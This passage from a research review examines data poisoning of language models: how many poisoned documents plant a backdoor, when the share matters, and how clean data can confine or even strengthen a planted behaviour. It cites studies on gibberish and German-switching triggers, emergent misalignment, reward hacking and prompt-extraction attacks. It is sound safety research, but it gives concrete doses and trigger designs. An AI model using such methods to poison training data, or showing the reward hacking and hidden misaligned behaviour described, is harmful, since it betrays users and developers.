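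Two studies also varied the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors, found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, while Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered when they planted a preference without a trigger.

### A near-constant number for backdoors

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study by Souly and colleagues. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data. They ran each of these eight set-ups three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, producing 72 models in total.

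To test for the gibberish backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase above 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size. With 500, Anthropic reports very similar final increases for all four sizes, between about 355 and 460.

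Comparing models of different sizes can't fully isolate the effect of clean data. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which could hide some of the dilution from the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data avoid this problem. In the 600-million-parameter models, gibberish appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean data came with them. This is good evidence against strong dilution, though it covers only a fourfold range of data.

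Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also gave poisoned batches to versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. All three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches.

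The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The clean examples were similar questions with English answers, so they taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, but adding a hundred times as many had little effect.

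Another experiment taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The researchers fitted an equation to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact numbers are not reliable. Many other equations would fit, as the researchers acknowledge, and their equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo puts the 80% point at 32 to 37 examples, well below the 50 to 90 they observed.

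The Llama experiment is also a weaker test of dilution. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. When they enlarged the dataset, they added only harmless instructions, which barely contradict the planted behaviour.

The required number also depends on the training method. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example affects the model, moved the 80% point from 20 poisoned examples to 90. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning if it had first trained on 10,000 examples rather than 1,000.

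Every behaviour in this study had a trigger, so the results don't show that 250 documents could make a model write gibberish in response to ordinary prompts, or favour a company in every conversation. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

### A trigger-free preference that depended on the share

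Draganov and colleagues tested whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters using Phantom Transfer, which hides a teacher model's preference in ordinary short answers. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 to favour Catholicism, using datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples with different proportions of poison. When 40% of the examples were poisoned, the method worked equally well with both datasets, although the smaller contained 2,000 poisoned examples and the larger 4,000.

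This is one comparison in one model with one target, and the datasets differ in size only by a factor of two. The two mixtures would also perform equally if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the maximum effect. A more direct test would keep the poisoned examples the same and add clean ones.

An experiment on subliminal learning provides some further support. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers almost eliminated the transfer of a preference by taking 25% of the training data from an unbiased teacher. The other 75% still came from the biased teacher, so a shortage of poisoned examples is unlikely to explain the result.

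The kind of prompt mattered too. When Draganov and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, Gemma-3 named Catholicism over 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% when they used 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts. Both datasets had the same number and share of poisoned examples, so number and share don't fully explain the effect of poisoning.

### Why a trigger could make the difference

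A simple calculation can reconcile the two results. It is an illustration rather than a finding of either study. Suppose the training data contain k poisoned and m clean responses to prompts that the model treats as alike. If the model shows the planted behaviour with probability p, its training error on these responses is

error = −k ln p − m ln(1 − p).

The error is lowest where its derivative is zero:

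−k/p + m/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = k / (k + m).

A model that fits its data therefore shows the behaviour on a prompt about as often as training examples with similar prompts did. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, m is zero for prompts that contain it, so the rate is 1 however much clean data the developer adds.

Without a trigger, clean examples make the poisoned behaviour less frequent. If all the prompts are alike, 250 poisoned examples produce the behaviour 25% of the time in a dataset of 1,000, but only 0.25% of the time in a dataset of 100,000. To keep the rate at 25% in the larger dataset, the attacker would need 25,000 poisoned examples.

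Many behaviours fall between these extremes because only some of the clean data contradict them. The table shows the rate the formula gives for 250 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples that contradict the behaviour | 1,000 examples in total | 100,000 in total | 10 million in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as with a trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 20% | 0.25% |
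| All | 25% | 0.25% | 0.0025% |

The relevant share is therefore the share of responses to similar prompts that are poisoned, which can be very different from the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use a more general formula that leads to a similar conclusion. They write the average training error as

L = (1 − ε) L_clean + ε L_poison,

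where ε is the poison share. The number of poisoned examples does not appear. If a single model can minimise both parts at once, that model is the best solution at any share above zero. A trigger makes this possible, because the model can behave normally without it and as the attacker wants with it. Without a trigger, the two parts conflict, and the best compromise depends on ε.

Halder and colleagues show that, if the error varies smoothly, a small share of poison should usually harm performance on clean text in proportion to the square of that share, so doubling the share would quadruple the harm. When they pretrained small models on data with random corruption, the harm followed a power of the share, but the exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. They measured general damage rather than a planted behaviour. They compared models trained on the same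 number of tokens, so the number and share of poisoned tokens rose together.

### Where the explanation fits and where it fails

The formula is consistent with the strong bias against Joe Biden that Bowen and colleagues planted in GPT-4o. Poisoned examples made up only 2% of the dataset but nearly all of the data on how to answer questions about Biden, so the formula predicts a rate close to 100%.

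It is less accurate for Qi and colleagues' mixtures of 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals. It predicts harmful responses 50% of the time without a trigger and 100% with one, but the measured rates were 23.0% and 63.3%.

The formula also implies that one document with a trigger should be enough for a backdoor, whereas 100 documents failed at every size in the gibberish experiment. A possible correction is to add a constant, c, for the model's existing tendency to behave normally:

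p = k / (k + m + c).

For a backdoor, m is zero, so the rate depends on k alone and is low when k is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues derive the same expression, k / (k + c), from a regression model of backdoor learning with unlimited clean data of a similar kind. In one of their experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones to learn to answer in German when the user's name was Michael.

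Even the corrected formula rises too gradually to explain the gibberish backdoor, which went from failure at 100 poisoned documents to clear success at 250. That increase can multiply k / (k + c) by at most 2.5. Clarke and colleagues also found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, which contradicts both versions of the formula.

Behaviours that the poisoned examples don't openly display are a bigger problem. In the experiment with Michael, the poisoned responses were lists of numbers, with no German. Removing the names from all the examples in nine versions of the experiment reduced the rate of German answers to 0% each time, even where it had been above 90%. This shows how much the trigger mattered, but dilution can't fully explain the drop, because some of these datasets contained no clean examples.

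Phantom Transfer raises the same difficulty. Draganov and colleagues removed answers that referred to Catholicism, so a model that copied the frequency of responses in its training data would never mention Catholicism. The formula can apply only if we count the teacher's hidden influence as the behaviour. It would then predict a rate of 75% when a quarter of the data comes from an unbiased teacher, but in the subliminal learning experiment the effect nearly vanished.

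The formula also doesn't define which prompts are similar. Models trained on bad career advice misbehave on subjects that the training examples never mention, so the poison must affect prompts that are quite different from it. A more general version gives each training example a weight, w, for its similarity to the test prompt x:

p(x) = (sum of w over poisoned examples) / (sum of w over all examples).

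This could explain why GPT-4o rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions after training on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations. The helpful conversations were probably more similar to those questions, so they would have had more weight despite their small number. But unless researchers can measure the weights independently, they could choose weights to fit almost any result.

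### Beliefs that clean data rarely mention

If the clean data contain almost nothing about an obscure company, few statements in them contradict a false claim about it. The formula therefore predicts that a fixed number of poisoned documents should be enough to make a model believe the claim, whatever the size of the corpus, as with a backdoor. The belief would still be trigger-free, because a user would only have to ask about the company to elicit it.

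Experiments on planted beliefs have not directly tested whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs about products during pretraining, but they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so their results can't show whether more clean data would have weakened those beliefs.

The closest evidence comes from research on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one model on ordinary data and another on the same data with extra texts inserted. These included synthetic biographies with details such as birthday, university and email address. They inserted some texts between 1 and 256 times and left others out for comparison. They also searched the original corpus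 for documents that matched the inserted texts and removed 7,540 of them.

The formula predicts that a model will learn these details equally well from either corpus, since neither contains much about the people in the biographies. But Wei and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion on nearly all their tests. The inserted texts were the same, but they made up 0.016% of the larger corpus and 0.08% of the smaller one.

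Forgetting is a likely reason. The larger corpus has more unrelated text between repetitions of a biography, so the model may lose some of what it learned from one repetition before the next. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing in models with 1 billion parameters. A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw them throughout. Clean data may therefore weaken a belief even when it doesn't contradict it.

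This evidence counts against the prediction, but memorising a biography differs from acquiring a false belief. An attacker would probably repeat one claim in different words, whereas most of the models in this study were trained on exact copies with several details to recall. The researchers also trained models on paraphrased biographies. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling details from a person's name alone than the one trained on exact copies. It is unclear whether knowledge learned this way would also be more resistant to dilution.

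Memorisation was weaker in the larger corpus, but this doesn't mean that an attacker would need five times as many documents in a corpus five times as large. The required number could grow more slowly than the corpus. Larger models also memorised texts after fewer repetitions, which could offset some of the dilution when developers increase model size and training data together.

In the gibberish experiment, the effect did not weaken comparably when the researchers kept the model's size fixed and varied the amount of clean data fourfold. This may be because the gibberish documents all taught a single simple association, while each biography contained several arbitrary facts. The experiments also used different data ranges and measures, which could explain the different results.

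### Objections in the public discussion

Commenters on the Phantom Transfer result proposed much the same explanation for why it depends on the share of poisoned examples. They argued that clean examples counteract a broad change in sentiment but not a backdoor. This suggests that the two studies don't contradict each other, though neither tested the same behaviour with and without a trigger.

One commenter questioned whether all the poisoned examples in Phantom Transfer carry the preference. Draganov and colleagues found that open-ended poisoned examples worked better when they added poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as arithmetic, than when they added clean examples. They concluded that the narrow answers contributed to the effect. The commenter suggested that those answers might be neutral, while clean examples weaken the preference. If so, the share of examples counted as poisoned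 is larger than the share that carries the preference.

Another dispute was over whether more sophisticated attacks need more poisoned data. A critic pointed out that "sophistication" can refer to the method of poisoning or to the planted behaviour, and that the model's abilities limit the behaviour. No amount of poisoned data could make a model scheme for an attacker if it were incapable of scheming. Comparisons of how much poisoned data attacks need therefore have to keep the behaviour and the model the same.

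It is also unclear how much the number matters in practice. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their material into the training data, rather than by how many examples they could write. A backdoor is still easier to plant if it needs few examples, whereas an attacker would need access to a large part of the relevant data to produce a behaviour that depends on the share of poisoned examples.

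### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive pretraining experiment would vary the number of poisoned documents and the size of the corpus separately and keep the model the same. The planted behaviour could be the switch from English to German, which is harmless and easy to measure without fine-tuning. One set of models would learn it with a trigger and another without. The table shows a possible design for the trigger-free models, with invented figures.

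| Poisoned documents | All documents | Poison share | Expected result if only the number matters | Expected result if only the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1% | Baseline | Baseline |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 0.2% | Same as baseline | Weaker |
| 50,000 | 1 million | 5% | Stronger | Stronger |
| 50,000 | 5 million | 1% | Stronger | Same as baseline |

Phantom Transfer's published comparison corresponds to the first and last rows. The second row is at least as important, because it adds clean data without changing the poison. The doses must also be large enough to produce a measurable effect. If the simple formula is right, a model with 250 poisoned documents among 5 million would switch to German in 0.005% of passages, and researchers would need about 60,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

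A second part of the experiment could plant false claims about invented companies. For each claim, the researchers would include no clean documents that contradict it, as many as support it, or ten times as many. They would repeat this in a small and a large corpus. If only contradiction weakens a belief, its strength should depend on the number of contradicting documents and not on the size of the corpus. If forgetting also weakens it, the belief should be weaker after training on the larger corpus even when nothing contradicts it.

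Wei and colleagues' design is a good template because it includes models trained on each corpus without the inserted texts. They also found that different kinds of inserted text barely interfered with one another, so one model could probably be used to test many invented companies. The trigger-free switch to German would need separate models, since it could affect answers about all the companies. Each condition would also need several runs, with the poisoned documents spread evenly through training, so that chance or timing is not mistaken for an effect of dose.

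## How clean data confines a broad behaviour to certain contexts

Clean data can also change where a planted behaviour appears. Suppose the poisoned examples differ noticeably from the clean ones, for instance because they are all about programming. A model can then fit both sets by behaving badly in conversations about programming and normally everywhere else. An attacker who wanted the behaviour on all inputs would have accidentally created a backdoor triggered by the topic of programming.

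### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether clean data confines emergent misalignment to certain contexts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of helpful conversations and the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' original experiment. They then asked each model the eight standard questions 100 times each. These questions, such as how to make a quick buck, had nothing to do with programming. One test used no system prompt. In the other, a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data.

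The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The figures for ordinary prompts are upper limits for every mixture with up to 90% insecure code.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt before fine-tuning, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the difference. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, the fine-tuned model's selectivity for the coding prompt was about 22 points. Some misalignment still appeared under that prompt when the share was only 5%. The format counts as a trigger under the test of natural occasion, because a model can recommend fraud as easily in plain text as in a Python string.

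Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad examples make a model somewhat worse in general and also teach it to behave badly in contexts like those of the examples. Clean data counteract the general effect but leave much of the contextual one. Both effects were visible in the original experiment, where GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and about 65% when the prompt suggested a coding context.

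Cues other than the exact system prompt also raised misalignment. It rose when the researchers put each question inside a template for a web application, and rose less when they added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available model, showed the same pattern. When they trained it on bad security advice instead of code, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which few testers would think to check.

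Results varied between questions, which the averages do not show. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, its misalignment under the coding prompt rose and fell as the share of insecure code increased. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the differences were too large to be noise. This pattern would not be expected if clean data steadily weakened the behaviour.

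### Poisonous fish recipes

Insecure code and friendly conversation differ in subject, format and style, so a model can separate them in many ways. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made the two sets much more alike by using only recipes. Recipes for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and all other recipes were safe. The harmful recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

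The researchers then asked the eight questions in their usual form and with a maritime theme. With 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave none to the ordinary versions of these questions. Its score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, matched the original model's, so that test would not have revealed the change.

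The confinement was less complete in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of harmful recipes, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some to several of these questions, even when only 10% of the recipes were harmful. The model may not have fully distinguished the recipes because they differ so little. GPT-4.1 may also be more prone to leakage, since its upper limit on ordinary questions was higher than GPT-4o's in the code experiment too.

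### Clean training after the bad examples

A developer who discovers that a model is misaligned might train it further on good examples. Wang and colleagues report that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. They tested the model on general questions, though, so the result doesn't show whether it would still misbehave in a coding context.

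Dubiński and colleagues tested whether any misaligned behaviour remains after training on clean data. They trained models first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. That is about ten answers out of 2,400, since three models each answered eight questions 100 times. The effect is probably real, because the original model gave no misaligned answers, but it is very small.

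Training on clean data after the insecure code worked far better than mixing the two. The original insecure code dataset has 6,000 examples, so mixing in 10,000 clean conversations makes the bad examples 37.5% of the total. Mixtures with shares on either side of that figure produced misaligned answers more than 22% of the time under the coding prompt. This is probably because a model trained on a mixture keeps seeing insecure code and so keeps relearning how to behave in that context, while a separate stage of clean data does not reinforce that behaviour.

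More misalignment may remain in other settings. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some remained despite about 43,000 clean examples. Dubiński and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used a more realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks as an agent.

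### Why other studies found effects at lower shares

If clean data can hide emergent misalignment even when 90% of the examples are bad, it is surprising that other researchers found changes at much lower shares. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that a 1% share of misaligned samples in ordinary fine-tuning data lowered honesty by more than 20%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports substantial dishonesty at shares of 1–5%, but its experiments are so similar that the two results may not be independent evidence.

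| Study | Bad examples | Clean examples | Smallest share with a clear effect on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | General conversation | None up to 90% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Correct code | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers on finance, health or law | Correct answers on the same subject | Above 75% |
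| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Misaligned samples | Ordinary fine-tuning data | 1%, for honesty |

The choice of clean data could explain part of the gap. When a dataset contains both right and wrong answers to health questions, nothing in the question predicts whether the answer will be right. The model can't learn to limit the bad behaviour to a particular context, so it may become slightly worse in general. When the clean data are conversations and the bad data are code, the context predicts the behaviour almost perfectly. The two rows for insecure code fit this explanation, since GPT-4o became mildly misaligned on general questions when the other examples were also code, but not when they were conversations. However, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers on the same subject, but found effects only at high shares of wrong answers.

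Differences in training could matter as much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. Models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training earlier avoided the problem in most cases. In models that could be trained only through a developer's service, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. Two studies with the same share of bad data could therefore disagree because one trained for longer or with a higher learning rate. The choice of model also matters when the share of bad data is low. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Qwen2.5-7B showed clear deception with 2% misaligned data, but Llama-3.1-8B did so only at about 30%.

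The 1% figure also comes from a test of honesty, which can detect a model that is not fully truthful under pressure. The eight standard questions detect different behaviour, such as praising dictators, so the low threshold for dishonesty is compatible with the lack of an effect on those questions. To find out how much the clean data matter, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same wrong health advice, mixed with correct health advice for one copy and general conversation for the other.

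### When clean examples strengthen the poison

In these experiments, bad examples alone were enough to change the model, and clean ones limited where the change appeared. Clarke and colleagues, however, found cases in which poisoned examples did almost nothing until they were mixed with clean ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

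The main experiment used subliminal learning. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German. It continued number sequences for a user called Michael, producing 5,000 lists that contained no German. The original model wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. After training, the researchers asked the student ordinary questions, such as how it was doing today.

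A student trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if the prompt mentioned another name or no name. In Gemma-3-4b, the rate for prompts mentioning Michael rose from 0% to 98.7% with the largest amount of clean data.

Training on the larger dataset also took more steps, so Clarke and colleagues repeated the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture. The student still never answered in German. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and the rate never exceeded 4.0%. In this model, neither longer training nor more poison had the same effect as adding clean examples.

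The name was also essential. Removing names from all the examples eliminated the German answers, as the previous section described. A preference for owls also depended on the name. With 10,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, the preference rose by about 50 percentage points more for Michael than for other users, but only if the poisoned lists included his name.

### Old bird names and reward hacking

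Two other experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on hidden signals from a teacher. Betley and colleagues had found that training a model on outdated bird names could give it a 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues paired 600 such examples with the name Michael, and Qwen3-8B then showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples in which users called James and Alice received current bird names, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for the other names stayed low.

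These rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge was lenient. In related runs with Gemma-3-4b, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as positive and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the rest contained scattered archaic details. But the same judge scored the models with and without clean data, so its leniency is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

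The other experiment concerns reward hacking, satisfying the letter of a grading rule while ignoring its purpose. For example, a model told that its definition will be scored on keyword density might write only a list of keywords. The poisoned examples showed an assistant reward hacking on harmless tasks. They also included an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training to make the model less likely to show it when nobody asks. In this experiment, the prompt gave passing the grading script as the model's only goal. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, under a prompt that called it a helpful assistant.

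Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%, although the model had seen a fifth as many bad examples. Some answers were extreme, such as suggesting human trafficking to someone who needed money. Under the helpful-assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%, no higher than normal. A system prompt similar to the inoculation prompt, but with no mention of grading scripts, produced a rate of 9.5%, so the behaviour did not need that exact wording to appear.

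The researchers chose the stage of training with the highest rate in each run, which inflates the results a little. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% when its stage was chosen the same way, so this choice can explain only a small part of the increase to 15.7%.

The results also depended on how closely the clean data resembled the poison. In the number experiment, replacing all the clean lists with ordinary instructions from Alpaca reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. In the reward-hacking experiment, the rate was 9.7% with clean examples from Alpaca and 6.0% with mathematics problems, about the same as with poisoned examples alone. The most effective clean examples were similar tasks without the trigger or the bad behaviour.

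### How credit moves from the task to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a small statistical model. It finds the combination of causes that best fits the data, with a penalty for large effects. Here the German trait has two possible causes, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so it is impossible to tell from the poisoned data which one is responsible.

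Let the full trait have size 1. Call the part that the student attributes to the task t and the part it attributes to the trigger g. With k poisoned examples and m clean ones, the student chooses t and g to minimise

k(1 − t − g)² + qmt² + at² + cg².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where t and g should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait, so attributing any of the trait to the task is a mistake. q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt. The last two terms are penalties that keep the student close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. The penalty on the trigger is larger because a name is a small part of the prompt, so the student has to change more for the name to affect its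 output.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qm)),

t = 1 / (1 + (a + qm)/k + (a + qm)/c).

With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the credit for the trigger is

g = 1 / (1 + 1,500/5,000 + 1,500/50) = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03,

and the credit for the task is t ≈ 0.96. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1), it becomes

g = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 1,500/100,050) ≈ 0.76,

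while t falls to about 0.01. The table shows the change in steps.

| Clean examples | Credit for the task | Credit for the trigger | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 36.6% | 11.0% |
| 5,000 | 18.6% | 62.6% | 18.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 76.0% | 22.8% |

Without clean data, the penalty is 50 for giving all the credit to the task and 1,500 for giving it all to the trigger, so the task gets nearly all of it. The clean examples raise the penalty for crediting the task to 100,050, so crediting the trigger now has the lower penalty. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so he gets German answers only in proportion to g.

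The formula also accounts for the type of clean data. At q = 0.01, 100,000 clean examples have the same effect as 1,000 closely matched ones, and at q = 0 they have no effect. With unlimited clean data of a similar kind, g approaches k / (k + c), the expression from the previous section that depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

Measurements inside Qwen3-8B support this account. Clarke and colleagues recorded how an instruction to answer in German changed the original model's activations, then measured how far each student's activations had moved in that direction. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was small for every name: 100 units for Michael and 51 for others. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael, while the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. These figures come from one student of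 each kind.

The regression fails in other ways. It predicts that no number of poisoned examples alone will give the trigger more than 3.2% of the credit, yet Gemma-3-4b began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. In another experiment, the student of a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers to Michael 70% of the time after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% of the time after training on 150,000 of each. With the same constants, the formula gives 0.75 and 0.98, the reverse of the observed order. It is best understood as an explanation of why contrast can help, not as a way to predict rates.

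### A trigger that the attacker did not choose

The same calculation can illustrate how clean data confines emergent misalignment to certain contexts, although Clarke and colleagues don't use it this way. Let t be the part of the bad behaviour the model shows on every prompt, and g the extra part it shows in a coding context. Code is far more prominent than a name, so suppose that both parts are equally easy to learn (a = c = 50). After training on 6,000 insecure examples alone, t and g are both about 0.50, so the behaviour appears at half strength on ordinary prompts and at full strength on coding ones. If ordinary conversations replace 600 of those examples, t falls to 0.07 and g rises to 0.92.

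That resembles what happened to GPT-4o, whose misalignment on ordinary questions almost vanished when a tenth of the data was clean. The attacker doesn't need a secret string, because the subject or format of the poisoned examples can serve as the trigger. However, the calculation doesn't explain why GPT-4.1's rates in a coding context were 31.2% at a 20% share and 43.3% at 90%, since it gives almost the same strength for both.

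Clarke and colleagues came closest to directly testing a trigger-free attack when they trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions 19–25% of the time. With 30,000 ordinary instructions added to the training data, the rate was 3.4–6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. When the bad examples included an inoculation prompt, the model still gave misaligned answers 49–54% of the time under that prompt, despite the same amount of clean data.

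It is unclear whether the student without the inoculation prompt remained misaligned in financial conversations. One of the four system prompts in the test described the model as a financial advisor, but the published rate is an average across all four, which could hide a modest effect.

Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The classifier then called 83.5% of those digits a 7 even without the patch, so the error mostly did not depend on the patch. Correctly labelled digits without the patch removed the error from ordinary pictures, but the classifier still called nearly every patched digit a 7, so the broad error had become a backdoor.

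It can be hard to predict how wide a range of contexts will trigger a learned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used examples that had taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a prompt had a particular format, and added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without that system prompt. They did so nearly every time with it, and at substantial rates when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. A second system prompt from the same study produced a much narrower trigger.

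Clean data can confine a behaviour to certain contexts only if something separates the poisoned prompts from the clean ones. Shu and colleagues planted brand mentions in responses to a random selection of varied instructions, so the model had no particular context to confine them to. But clean examples contradict this kind of poison most directly, which should make the behaviour less frequent. An attacker who wants a behaviour on all inputs may therefore get one that appears only in some contexts, or one that appears in all of them but inconsistently.

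The evidence is too limited to treat this as a general law. Clarke and colleagues added triggers on purpose, and their language experiments used two small models, mostly with LoRA. Dubiński and colleagues found unintended triggers in larger models, but only after fine-tuning on data that differed from the clean examples in obvious ways. Neither study covers pretraining, where the clean text is so varied that some of it will resemble almost any poisoned document.

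A confined behaviour can still affect many people. The coding prompt is a trigger for someone who uses a general chatbot, but a company that builds a programming assistant might put similar instructions at the start of every conversation. All of its users would then be in the context where the model misbehaves.

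## Trigger-free poisoning in pretraining

Few researchers have tested trigger-free poison in pretraining data, because a direct test requires training models from scratch. In the main experiments, researchers planted biased comparisons, false medical information and expectations about how AI systems behave.

### Four attacks on models trained from scratch

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. In most runs, 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, were poison. The researchers wrote the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant and scattered it at random through the training data. They used the text formats of five existing chat models, all different from the format their own models would later learn, because a real attacker would not know a developer's plans for post-training.

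They then trained each model with SFT and DPO on two public datasets, one of helpful conversations and one of human judgements about safe responses. The table shows what remained of each attack afterwards.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Responses with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt revealed, best of ten attempts | Larger models revealed more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
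| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Unsafe responses | No consistent increase |
| Biased comparisons | No | Which of two answers is more probable | Consistent bias towards the planted answer |

The second attack could expose confidential instructions that a company places in its chatbot's prompt. In the smallest model, it was less effective than the handwritten attack, perhaps because that model was worse at following instructions.

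In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the third attack failed because ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor. In the version published in 2025, they report that the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, because they had not learned to answer harmful requests coherently. The later explanation means the experiment doesn't show that safety training removes this kind of backdoor. It also suggests that some behaviours need more poison, or a more capable model, than others.

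### Planting a preference between two products

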